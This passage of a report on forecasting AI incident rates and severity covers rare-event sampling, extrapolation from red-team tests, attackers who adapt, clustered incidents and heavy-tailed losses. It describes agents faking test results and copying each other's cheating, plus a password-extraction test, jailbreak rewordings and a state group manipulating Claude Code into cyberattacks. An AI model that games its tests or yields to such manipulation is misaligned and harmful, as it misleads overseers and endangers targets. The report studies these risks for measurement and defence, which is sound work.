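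The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary answers per query, too few to measure probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, so it cannot confirm the much smaller estimates, including one of about 5 in a trillion.

This efficiency let the researchers test 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Another model wrote the rewordings, without trying to trick the models being tested. For a question about spreading xenophobia, one rewording raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will answer people who word the same request differently.

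Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risks in the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request probably had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk of an entirely new request would be harder.

This version of importance sampling also requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. It relies on an AI judge to recognise harm, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason before answering. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for an altered model by sampling only from the original and periodically shifting effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to produce the rare output.

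A probability alone does not show a developer what to fix. *PosteriorBench* (2026) addresses the related problem of efficiently finding likely examples of a rare behaviour. These examples would help a developer see when the behaviour arises and what form it takes.

### Forecasts that were too low

The extrapolation performed much worse on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using 85,601 English WildChat prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, then forecast the highest probability in larger sets of prompts. They repeated each test 200 times.

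The forecasts were too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. With 44 test prompts, fewer than Jones and colleagues used, the typical shortfall at the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst ranged from a factor of 5 to 246 across models. Errors did not consistently grow or shrink with model size.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to several causes. Chance usually pushes the forecast up when the analyst fits a line to the ten highest scores. The scores may also follow a curve, which makes the forecast too low if the most dangerous queries become more dangerous faster than the line predicts, and too high if they level off.

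The test may also miss a rare but dangerous kind of query. In one experiment, the researchers told a model to keep a password secret and gave it prompts designed to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts had about a 13% chance of including one, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance. The line fitted to the test results therefore usually described only the weaker attacks.

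This may explain why the earlier study found fewer underestimates. Its queries for each substance came from one model following one instruction, so they were probably more alike than prompts from real users.

A larger test does not necessarily solve the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum separately analyzed toxic prompts using Qwen3 0.6B and a similar measure of offensive replies, always forecasting for a deployment ten times the size of the test. On average, the forecasts were too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by multiplying them all by the same safety factor.

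### Training a model to fail predictably

If common queries provide little information about rare ones, no forecasting formula can supply what is missing. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that its risk on common queries predicts its risk on rare ones.

During training, the researchers repeatedly split a large collection of queries into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They fit the line to the small set, measure how far it misses the highest scores in the large set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This training could make the forecast accurate by making the model more dangerous. In one trial that had no safeguard against this and used the same split throughout, the forecasts improved, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore makes only adjustments that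 would lower a query's risk.

In the password experiment, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords held out of training. Training the model to protect the password reduced it less than sixfold. Both approaches greatly reduced the highest risk. In a second experiment, an agent crossed a grid, and the forecaster could miss the danger from rare layouts full of traps. There the error fell 14-fold, about the same as with ordinary training for better performance.

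The first attempts on real toxic prompts damaged the models. Many replies were mostly asterisks, and the researchers do not count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence for the method. A version designed to change the model as little as possible improved the forecasts for 33 of 40 sets of prompts and cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.2. With this version, the models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

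The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. For example, a model might learn to avoid an offensive first word but use one later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in the password experiment by sampling longer replies and found no leaks from the trained model.

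### From harmful output to harm

These methods estimate how often a model produces a certain kind of output, but an incident also requires that somebody comes to harm. Broadwater counts every answer that the judge does not label safe, including gibberish, as a failure. Calculator hacking is misleading but would rarely injure anyone. Unsafe help with self-harm could contribute to a death, but often does not.

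OpenAI describes its forecasts for GPT-5.6 as rates of unsafe outputs from the model and notes that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. A filter may block the answer, the user may ignore it, or a plan based on it may fail. The incident rate is therefore

Rate of harmful outputs × share that reach users × share that users act on × share of those actions that cause harm

Suppose the assistant produces 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 simulated conversations. If 20% of those outputs would get past the filters in deployment, users would act on 4% of the ones that do, and 10% of those actions would cause harm, we would expect 0.08 incidents per million conversations, which matches the assistant's observed rate. But other combinations of percentages would give the same rate, and we can't tell from the eight incidents which combination is right.

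The developer can still estimate the overall ratio of known incidents to harmful outputs. At 10 harmful outputs per 100,000 conversations, the first 100 million conversations would have included 10,000 harmful outputs, or 1,250 for every known incident. The exact limits for a count of eight incidents put the ratio between about one in 630 and one in 2,900. If a simulation of an updated assistant predicted 15 harmful outputs per 100,000 conversations instead of 10, the same ratio would give 0.12 incidents per million conversations, and 228 further incidents instead of 152.

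As with near misses, this works only if the ratio stays the same. If the update made bad advice more convincing, users would act on it more often, and the projection would be too low.

A separate ratio for each kind of output would be more reliable than a combined one. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts 87 times as often as it gave unsafe help with self-harm, so a combined total would mostly reflect the fabricated facts. With only eight incidents, most kinds of output would have one incident or none, so the analyst would need data from elsewhere.

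To collect those data, a developer could follow up on a random sample of harmful outputs instead of waiting for complaints. It could check its logs to see whether a filter blocked each answer and what the user did next in the conversation. With users' consent, it could use surveys, insurance claims or medical records to find out what happened afterwards. It would also need to compare these users with similar users who received safe answers, since some people would have come to harm anyway.

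Such a study would need to observe 96 incidents to estimate the ratio to within about 20%. At one incident per 1,250 harmful outputs, that would mean following 120,000 harmful outputs, twelve times as many as the assistant has produced so far. Measuring the intermediate steps would take fewer cases, because users act on harmful answers more often than those actions cause harm.

The link between a failure and its harm is easier to observe for agents. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the tool logs record the deletion and may show whether a backup restored them. The developer would still have to ask the customer what the loss cost.

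## Attackers who adapt and incidents that spread

Replaying past conversations can't show how a model will respond to an attack nobody has invented yet. The projection for the assistant has the same gap because it assumes users are passive.

Suppose one wording in 100,000 gets the assistant to help with a fraud. Few ordinary users would try such a wording, but an attacker who tests 230,000 wordings by computer has a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse and share it. The search would add only about 0.01% to the assistant's planned 2 billion conversations, yet it could raise the incident rate in all later conversations.

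Attackers also switch methods when the developer blocks one. If a new filter completely stops a method that causes 10 incidents a month, but 60% of the attackers switch to another method that works half as often, they will still cause three incidents a month. The filter will therefore reduce incidents by seven a month rather than 10.

A record without misuse may mean only that nobody has learned how to misuse the model yet. If the first 100 million conversations contain no misuse incidents, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 57 incidents in the remaining 1,900 million. That limit holds only if later attackers are no more capable than early ones.

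### The quiet period after release

Software security has long records of how attackers learn. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets somebody break a program's security. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, using data on more than 30,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between 1999 and early 2008.

Reports of ordinary bugs usually peak just after a release and then decline, because users soon run into the obvious faults. Vulnerability discoveries often started slowly instead. In 431 of the 700 releases studied (62%), the time from release to the first vulnerability was longer than the time from the first to the second. The researchers call this the honeymoon effect. The median time to the first vulnerability was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54, compared with about 1 if the rate of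 discovery were constant.

Most of the first vulnerabilities (77%) also affected earlier versions of the program, where nobody had noticed them, so they were not simply the easiest to find. Clark and colleagues suggest that attackers need time to become familiar with a program. Finding one flaw may then give them knowledge or tools for finding the next, or attract other attackers. They did not test which of these explanations is right.

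Early counts can be very misleading under these conditions. Windows XP had 28 vulnerabilities in its first year but 119 in a later year, about six years after it went on sale. An analyst who assumed the first year was typical would have predicted less than a quarter of the later number.

The size of the honeymoon effect is uncertain. The paper gives median ratios of 1.23 for open-source releases and 1.48 for closed-source ones, but the overall median of 1.54 should not be higher than both. The paper also uses public disclosure dates, and some attackers may have known about a flaw earlier.

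New versions don't always get a quiet period. About a fifth of the first vulnerabilities were already public when the new version came out. Accounting for these reduced the median first wait to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0. A new AI model may likewise share weaknesses with its predecessor, and old attacks could then work on the first day.

The assistant's own record does not look like a honeymoon, because its first incident came after only 3 million conversations and the gaps between incidents then grew. But if all eight incidents were accidents, they provide no evidence of when attackers will learn to misuse it.

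### Forecasting the discovery of flaws

Researchers have fitted many curves to the cumulative number of vulnerabilities in a program. Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, tested eight of them on 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. They fitted each curve to the record up to a given month, then checked how well it matched the counts for the following months.

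In the first year after a release, a straight line gave the best forecasts for up to 12 months ahead. In the second and third years, an S-shaped curve did best:

Expected vulnerabilities by month t = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

Here B is the eventual total, and A and C determine how quickly the curve rises and where it starts. Discovery is slow at first, speeds up as people learn about the program, and then levels off. Even this curve fitted well in only 39% of 3,895 samples, and it could be rejected in 23%.

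Two of the other curves, which have the same formulas as the Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto models of reliability growth, were adequate at best for forecasts three months ahead in the first year. *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (2012), which tested six models on three browsers, had already concluded that reliability models do not seem to apply to security.

A straight line means a constant rate, so these results give some support to simple scaling over a short period, but none over a whole lifetime, because the line fitted poorly by the third year. As with adoption curves, early data can fit S-shaped curves with many different totals.

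Industry-wide forecasts can go wrong when the people searching for flaws change their methods. FIRST, an association of security response teams, forecasts the number of new entries in the main public list of vulnerabilities, and its 2025 forecast was off by only 7.48%. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) reports a median forecast of 59,427 new entries for 2026, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673.

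*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports that by the end of April the CVE count was 46% above the path expected under an original forecast of 43,757, and it raises the forecast for the year to 65,632. The revised figure is only 10% above the median that Infosecurity Magazine reports and well inside the interval, so the wide interval proved more useful than the lower point forecast.

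Gamblin attributes nearly all of the excess to two organisations and does not think software suddenly became less secure. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) also mentions AI-assisted bug hunting, cleared backlogs and closer scrutiny of open-source programs. Attackers can use AI to search for flaws too, so an AI model that stays in service for a year or more faces attackers whose tools keep improving, even if its developer never changes the model.

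### Can an analyst put a probability on an attack?

Security analysts disagree about whether the methods used for accidents can work for attackers at all. In 2010, Ezell and colleagues defended a formula used in US counter-terrorism:

Risk = probability of attack × probability that it succeeds × consequences

They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows. In that respect, they saw no fundamental difference between a terrorist attack and a natural disaster.

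Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers can respond to a risk estimate, so their choices are not random draws. Suppose analysts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker sees the ranking. The attacker might avoid the top two because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The third-ranked attack then becomes the most likely. Another attacker might trust the ranking and choose the top attack, which would make the analysts' top prediction correct whichever attack they had ranked first.

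Keeping the estimate secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers do their own research. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can either reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000 or reduce the deaths from each to 200,000.

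The attacker seems certain to choose B, so the defender might concentrate on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will. Otherwise, the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Concentrating on B then leads to 180,000 expected deaths:

0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

Splitting the defences leads to only 144,000:

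(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 200,000 = 144,000

Past success rates can mislead a defender too. Brown and Cox give this invented record:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

A defender who knew only the totals would strengthen the defences against A. If the attackers then switched to B, the success rate would nearly double for skilled attackers and double for unskilled ones. An AI developer could make the same mistake when reading its logs if skilled attackers had mostly used one method so far.

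Game theory instead models both sides' choices together to find a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. In the example with attacks A and B, suppose the attacker can do no research and wants to kill as many people as possible, and both sides know all the figures. In equilibrium, the defender splits its defences 80% of the time and concentrates on B the other 20%, while the attacker chooses B 80% of the time. The expected number of deaths is 108,000.

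Real opponents rarely know so much about each other. Adversarial risk analysis doesn't assume they do, and it advises only one side. As *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) explains, the analyst uses probabilities to describe the opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and way of reasoning, then estimates how likely each action is. This also takes fewer inputs than Bayesian game theory. For a simple game with n players, *Insider threat modeling* (2019) counts n − 1 probability distributions instead of n(n − 1), so a three-player game needs two instead of six.

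Ezell answered the criticism by pointing out that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) responded that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have.

The argument for using probability is partly right. In the example with attacker research, the defender doesn't know what the attacker will discover, but can still calculate a 60% chance of attack B by considering each possible discovery, and that probability validly describes what the defender knows. The calculation fails if the analyst leaves out the research or assumes that attackers will ignore new defences. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can sometimes model what attackers may learn. When this isn't possible, they recommend considering a range of probabilities and choosing the defence with the smallest worst-case expected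 loss.

A lifetime projection should treat the rate of misuse as dependent on what the developer does. Giving results for several assumptions about attackers is also more honest than extending one past rate.

### A sudden rise followed by a patch

One simple model of attackers' learning assumes that the incident rate jumps when an attack method becomes public and falls back when the developer fixes the weakness. The expected number of extra incidents is

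(rate during the surge − normal rate) × exposure before the patch

Suppose a new method raises the assistant's rate tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.8 incidents per million conversations. At 2.2 million conversations a day, the result depends heavily on how quickly the developer responds:

| Conversations before the patch | Approximate time | Extra incidents | All future incidents |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 million | 11 days | 18 | 170 |
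| 100 million | 45 days | 72 | 224 |
| 400 million | 180 days | 288 | 440 |

Late reports would slow the response. If reporting delays averaged 90 days, as in the earlier example, there would be about 18 incidents in the first ten days of the surge, but the developer would know of only one.

Sometimes the rate rises and never falls back, as *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes for deepfake incidents. The assistant would have 836 further incidents instead of 152 if its rate rose tenfold halfway through its remaining conversations and stayed there.

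The number of surges is uncertain too. Suppose surges occur as a Poisson process, with an average of two in the rest of the assistant's life, and each lasts 100 million conversations. The expected number of future incidents is 152 + 2 × 72 = 296. There is a 14% chance of no surge and a 5% chance of five or more. The 95% prediction interval runs from about 140 to 530, even assuming every rate is known exactly. Without surges, at a constant rate of 0.08, the interval would be about 128 to 176.

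The assistant's eight incidents aren't enough to estimate the normal rate or the frequency, height and length of surges, all of which this model needs. Three of the incidents occurred in the first 15 million conversations, which might have been a small surge. But at a constant rate of 0.08 per million conversations, three or more would occur in that period 12% of the time. If there has been no surge so far, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 57 surges in the remaining conversations. At 72 extra incidents each, they would add about 4,100 incidents.

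A surge can also hit many businesses at once. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three model providers. An insurer with 100 customers using the same model would therefore get much less protection from averaging their losses than if those losses were independent.

### Incidents that trigger others

In a surge, many incidents share an outside cause, such as a newly published method. Incidents can also cause one another, for example when a successful fraud attracts imitators. A self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, models this by raising the incident rate after every incident:

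Rate at exposure t = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

The background rate μ is the rate of incidents not caused by earlier ones. The sum covers all past incidents tᵢ, and φ describes how much each one raises the rate and how quickly its effect fades. The area under φ, called the branching ratio n, is the average number of further incidents that one incident triggers directly.

If n is 0.5, each background incident leads to an average of half an incident directly, a quarter through those, an eighth through the next ones, and so on:

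1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2

The total is therefore double the number of background incidents. It also varies more, because incidents arrive in clusters. If S is the size of a cluster, the long-run ratio of the variance to the mean is the average of S² divided by the average of S. When the number of direct successors follows a Poisson distribution, these averages are 1/(1 − n)³ and 1/(1 − n), so the ratio is

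1/(1 − n)² = 1/0.5² = 4

A Poisson process would have a ratio of 1. Both the total and the variation grow rapidly as n approaches 1:

| Branching ratio n | Total incidents per background incident | Variance-to-mean ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |

At n = 1 or above, the expected total has no limit in the model. In practice, attackers would run out of targets or the developer would step in.

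The effect on the assistant's projection depends on when imitation began. If n has been 0.5 all along, the observed rate of 0.08 already includes the triggered incidents, so the projection stays at 152, but the standard deviation due to chance doubles from about 12 to 25. If imitation is only now beginning, 0.08 is the background rate, and the projection doubles to about 304 with a standard deviation of 35.

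Clustering also makes the observed rate less reliable. With a variance-to-mean ratio of 4, eight incidents provide roughly as much information as two independent ones. The range around the projection of 152 would then be about 18 to 549, using the exact limits for a count of two, compared with 66 to 300 for eight independent incidents.

The assistant's record provides some evidence against rapid imitation, because its incidents were all at least 5 million conversations apart. If triggered incidents always followed within 5 million conversations, and each incident triggered an average of 0.5 others (n = 0.5), the chance that none of the eight triggered another would be e^(−4), or 1.8%. Under the same timing assumption, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper limit of 3/8 for n. At that limit, the total number of incidents would still be 1.6 times the number of background incidents.

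Slower imitation would be almost impossible to detect. If imitators took 50 million conversations to appear, their incidents would be spread out and look like background incidents. Some might not have happened yet, and reporting delays could hide others. An analyst would have to estimate n and the imitation delay from a longer record of similar incidents, or show how the projection changes under several assumed values.

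### What the records of AI misuse show

Public records of AI misuse are too incomplete to supply those values. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-enabled attacks were causing more data breaches at large financial companies. Verizon's annual reports recorded 117 breaches at such companies in the year to October 2024 and 50 the following year, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300.

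The researchers think the fall at large companies probably reflects changes in who gave Verizon data. The size of the company was unknown for 892 of the 1,300 breaches. No source separated attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and there was no count of failed attacks. The researchers therefore did not classify either the number of breaches or the number of attacks as rising or falling.

Estimates of the number of victims of deepfake investment scams vary widely. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI and about 62,000 in a category it associates with AI-generated media. If only 4.8% of victims complain, as older surveys of consumer fraud suggest, the larger figure implies about 1.2 million victims, 280 times the number of complaints that mentioned AI.

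Total investment fraud complaints rose by about half, from 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The researchers thought scam attempts had probably grown even faster, which would mean a smaller share succeeded. They had too little evidence to measure this and left the case unclassified.

Developers can see some misuse that never reaches public records. Mengesha and colleagues summarise several developers' reports. In 2025, Google's threat researchers found the first malicious programs that call a language model while running, and an underground market for AI attack tools. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first documented large-scale cyberattack with minimal human intervention. A state-sponsored group had manipulated Claude Code into targeting financial institutions, technology companies and government agencies.

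Verizon's 2026 report used Anthropic's data on 793 attackers who broke its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median attacker asked for help with about 15 techniques, and a few asked for help with 40 to 50. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and expand already well-known methods.

The figure of 793 cannot serve as an incident count, because it leaves out attackers Anthropic did not detect and includes some who may not have harmed anyone. The range of techniques is more informative, because someone who already uses 15 techniques probably has alternatives when a developer blocks one. A patch may therefore prevent fewer incidents than the blocked method had been causing.

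### If cheating spreads between agents

AI agents that work together might also copy one another's misbehaviour. Trout and colleagues recommend that risk modellers' catastrophe scenarios include failures that emerge among several agents.

Suppose an agent in a network has a 5% chance of cheating on a task, for example by faking a test result, if its neighbours are honest, and a 45% chance if one of them cheats.

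The branching ratio depends on both the 45% and how many neighbours each agent has. If each cheating agent had one honest neighbour, it would cause an average of 0.4 more agents to cheat, and the spread would die out. With three honest neighbours, it would cause an average of 1.2 more, and cheating would spread through much of the network. A developer who counted how many agents with a cheating neighbour also cheated could overstate the effect of imitation, because when one agent copies another, both are counted even though only one learned from the other.

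Cheating on a task often harms nobody outside the team. Agents that work for different customers usually can't see one another's work, so cheating that spread within one team couldn't spread directly to another. Imitation would matter most for businesses that run many agents in a shared workspace, where one bad example could lead to dozens of harmful actions.

If the assistant's agents worked in such teams, its developer could treat each outbreak as one cluster and record how many agents took part. The number of clusters would then follow a Poisson distribution more closely than the number of harmful actions would. The developer could also estimate the branching ratio in real use from logs of which agents had seen one another's work.

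## Severity: when a few events cause most of the harm

At $10,000 each, the assistant's 152 expected future incidents would cost $1.52 million. If one of them cost $5 million instead, the total would be about $6.5 million.

A few events often cause most of the harm in cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) lists 719 malicious data breaches with an average loss of $24.94 million and a median of $0.53 million. Multiplying the number of breaches by the median loss would give about one forty-seventh of the actual total.

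How an analyst defines an incident affects the average severity as well as the count. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) gives the example of an AI vision system on a production line that passes a whole defective batch, causing thousands of identical claims. An analyst could record 1,000 claims of $10,000 each as 1,000 ordinary incidents or as one incident costing $10 million. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one insured event or two.

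### Measuring severity

Money is the most convenient unit because analysts can add it up, but they have to decide which losses to include. Trout and colleagues suggest that a disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars if it also made insurers withdraw and businesses stop adopting AI.

Insurance records show only part of the loss, because insurers don't cover the part below a policy's deductible or above its limit (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*). Liability claims can also take decades to settle (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025, *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*), so the known cost of a new model's first incidents may keep rising for years.

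Many harms have no market price, so some databases rate severity in ordered levels instead. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* has 13 categories, including physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, each with five levels from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". As in the rest of MIT's incident tracker, a language model assigns the levels. One incident can appear in several categories, so adding up the categories would count it more than once.

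The levels rank incidents by severity but don't show how much worse each level is than the one below. Suppose an analyst numbers them 1 to 5 and adds up the scores. Eight incidents at level 2 would score 16, while seven at level 1 and one at level 5 would score 12. But if each level were ten times as harmful as the one below, the second group would have done about 125 times as much harm.

Combining unlike harms also requires a value judgement. Suppose one model deletes 500 customers' files, costing each customer $10,000, and another contributes to one death. The second model did more harm only if the analyst values a life at more than $5 million. Reporting deaths, financial losses and privacy violations separately avoids hiding that choice in a single total.

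Some harms are too small for anyone to report. If 1% of the assistant's remaining 1.9 billion conversations contained a mistake that wasted $1 of somebody's time, the cost would be $19 million, more than 12 times the $1.52 million from the projected incidents. MIT acknowledges that its scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation. A developer could estimate small, unreported harms from random samples of conversations or from user surveys.

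### Why the average is usually too low

The Pareto distribution is a simple model of a heavy tail. If the smallest loss is m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

A lower tail exponent α means a heavier tail. The average loss is αm/(α − 1) if α is above 1. At 1 or below, the average is infinite, because larger losses don't become rare fast enough to offset their size.

Suppose the smallest loss from an incident is $10,000:

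| Tail exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of expected harm from the worst 1% of incidents | Chance that eight incidents average less than the mean |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | $15,900 | $30,000 | 22% | About 75% |
| 1.2 | $17,800 | $60,000 | 46% | About 85% |
| 1.1 | $18,800 | $110,000 | 66% | About 91% |

Lowering the exponent from 1.5 to 1.1 raises the expected cost of 152 future incidents from $4.6 million to $16.7 million but barely changes the median. Typical incidents therefore provide little information about the mean.

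The average of eight incidents usually falls short of the true mean because the record lacks the worst cases. At an exponent α of 1.2, there is a 92% chance that none of the eight belongs to the worst 1%. Without that 1%, the mean would be about $32,000 instead of $60,000. A longer record makes the shortfall smaller but not much less likely. As the number of incidents grows, the chance that their average is too low approaches 1/α, or 83% here.

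A longer record also contains larger losses. With the same exponent, the largest of eight losses would typically be about $80,000, and the largest of the next 152 about $900,000.

### Fitting only the largest losses

Real losses rarely follow a Pareto curve across their whole range. The peaks-over-threshold method fits a curve only to losses above a threshold u. Extreme-value theory, which researchers have also used to forecast elicitation probabilities, shows that many distributions have nearly the same shape above a high threshold. This shape is the generalised Pareto distribution:

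P(X > x) = p (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here p is the share of losses above the threshold, and σ sets the scale. The shape parameter ξ is 1/α when the tail is heavy.

The analyst first chooses a threshold high enough to keep ordinary losses from distorting the fit but low enough to leave enough losses to analyze. The analyst then estimates σ and ξ from the losses above the threshold and uses the formula to calculate the chance of larger losses.

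In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) applied a version of this method to 60,985 losses from cybercrime complaints to the French gendarmerie. Their algorithm set the threshold at about €10,000, which 3.4% of the losses exceeded, and estimated ξ at 0.81 and σ at €8,087. Under that fit, about one loss in 150,000 would exceed €10 million. A sample of 61,000 would probably contain no such loss, so the estimate depends on the fitted curve still holding for losses that large.

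Eight incidents are too few for this method. Even if all eight belonged to a Pareto tail with a known minimum of $10,000, an estimated exponent of 1.2 would have an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 2.16. The mean loss could then be as low as $19,000 or infinite.

In practice, most of the eight incidents would fall below the threshold. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2022) gives the variance of a common estimator of α as roughly α²/k, where k is the number of losses used. Estimating α to within 20% therefore takes about 100 losses above the threshold. If only 3.4% of incidents exceeded it, the developer would need about 2,900 incidents. At the current rate, that would take 37 billion conversations, more than 18 times the number planned for the assistant's lifetime.

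### Tails in comparable fields

The estimates below come from Maillart and Sornette's *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2008), Henderson and colleagues, Dacorogna and colleagues, Albrecher and Beirlant, and a review in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024).

| Losses | Tail exponent | Finite mean? |
|---|---:|---|
| Personal identities lost per data breach | 0.6 to 0.8 | No |
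| Organisations affected per cyber event (over 150 events) | 0.74 | No |
| Cybercrime losses in France (60,985 losses) | 1.21 to 1.26 | Yes |
| Large marine liability claims | 0.9 to 1.25 | Uncertain |
| Some windstorm losses | About 0.7 | No |
| Most major types of damage insurance | 1 to 2 | Yes, if above 1 |

When the exponent α is below 1, total losses tend to grow faster than the number of events. Maillart and Sornette calculate that the total number of lost identities grows in proportion to time raised to the power 1/α. At an exponent of 0.7, a 20-fold increase in incidents, from 8 to 160, would multiply the typical total by about 72.

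But counts of identities and victims don't measure losses in dollars. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that the loss per record falls as breaches get larger. If the cost of an event grew with the number of victims raised to the power 0.6, an exponent of 0.74 for victims would become 0.74/0.6, or about 1.23, for cost, and the mean cost would be finite.

Researchers disagree about how stable these tails are. Maillart and Sornette found an "exceptionally stable" exponent that was the same across organisations of different types and sizes. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that the largest breaches were growing significantly faster than moderately large ones. For hacks since 2014, a Pareto curve with an upper limit and a lognormal curve fitted about equally well. The choice of curve matters because a lognormal distribution always has a finite mean. *Aggregate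 Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes research that fitted lognormal curves to breach sizes.

The result can depend on the method even with a large sample. When Dacorogna and colleagues applied the standard Hill estimator to the French data, they got an exponent of 1.04 instead of 1.24. Above a €10,000 threshold, an exponent of 1.24 implies an average loss of about €52,000, while 1.04 implies about €260,000. The difference between the two estimates is probably larger than chance would produce. The paper gives a 95% interval for the Hill estimate equivalent to exponents of 0.73 to 1.82, which includes both results, but its formula gives an interval about ten times narrower, roughly 1.00 to 1.09.

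Peters and colleagues found similar instability in 3,792 cyber losses. Their estimates varied greatly with the choice of estimator and with how many of the largest losses they removed, and the resulting insurance premiums ranged from affordable to prohibitively expensive. Removing a loss can be reasonable if the reported amount is unreliable, but the largest losses contain most of the information about the tail.

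Henderson and colleagues extended their curve to an event 100 times as large as the 2023 MOVEit data theft, which had the most victims of any event in their claims data. They estimated that such an event would happen once every 206 years on average, but the standard deviation across 10,000 resampled datasets was 621 years. The estimate is too uncertain to give insurers much reassurance, although the researchers consider it encouraging. A lognormal curve also fit the data at least as well as theirs.

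*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* acknowledges that no dataset can prove that a mean is infinite. An analyst can still show how the projection changes across plausible tail exponents.

### When nothing severe has happened

The assistant has had no severe incidents. The rule of three gives an upper bound on how often they could plausibly occur but no information about how bad they would be, so an analyst has to estimate severity from other sources.

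One option is to borrow a distribution from similar harms. Trout and colleagues argue that a data breach or bad financial advice has much the same legal cost whether a person or an AI model caused it. If the assistant's incidents each cost at least $10,000 and had the French exponent of 1.24, the expected cost of 152 of them would be about $7.9 million. Borrowing a distribution is reasonable for a single mistake, but an AI model can repeat the same mistake for thousands of customers after one update. The borrowed distribution would then be least reliable in the tail, where the analyst most needs it to be accurate.

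Caps make the mean finite. Some are physical. Albrecher and Beirlant describe German flood losses from 1980 to 2013, for which the estimated maximum in a year was 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings. Others are financial, such as a limit on how much an AI agent can spend. The table shows the mean loss if any loss above the cap counts as equal to it, with the same $10,000 minimum:

| Cap on one loss | Mean at exponent 1.2 | Mean at exponent 0.74 |
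|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 million | $47,000 | $203,000 |
| $1 billion | $55,000 | $739,000 |
| $100 billion | $58,000 | $2.5 million |

The choice of cap makes little difference at an exponent of 1.2 but largely determines the answer at 0.74, and a general-purpose model has no obvious maximum harm to use as the cap. Trout and colleagues suggest finding the upper end through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Testers can show that a certain level of harm is possible, but they can't rule out something worse.

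Structured expert judgement combines estimates from several specialists. In one common version, the experts also answer questions with known answers, and the analyst gives more weight to those who judge their own uncertainty well. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers priced their risks accurately by the 1970s despite having very little data.
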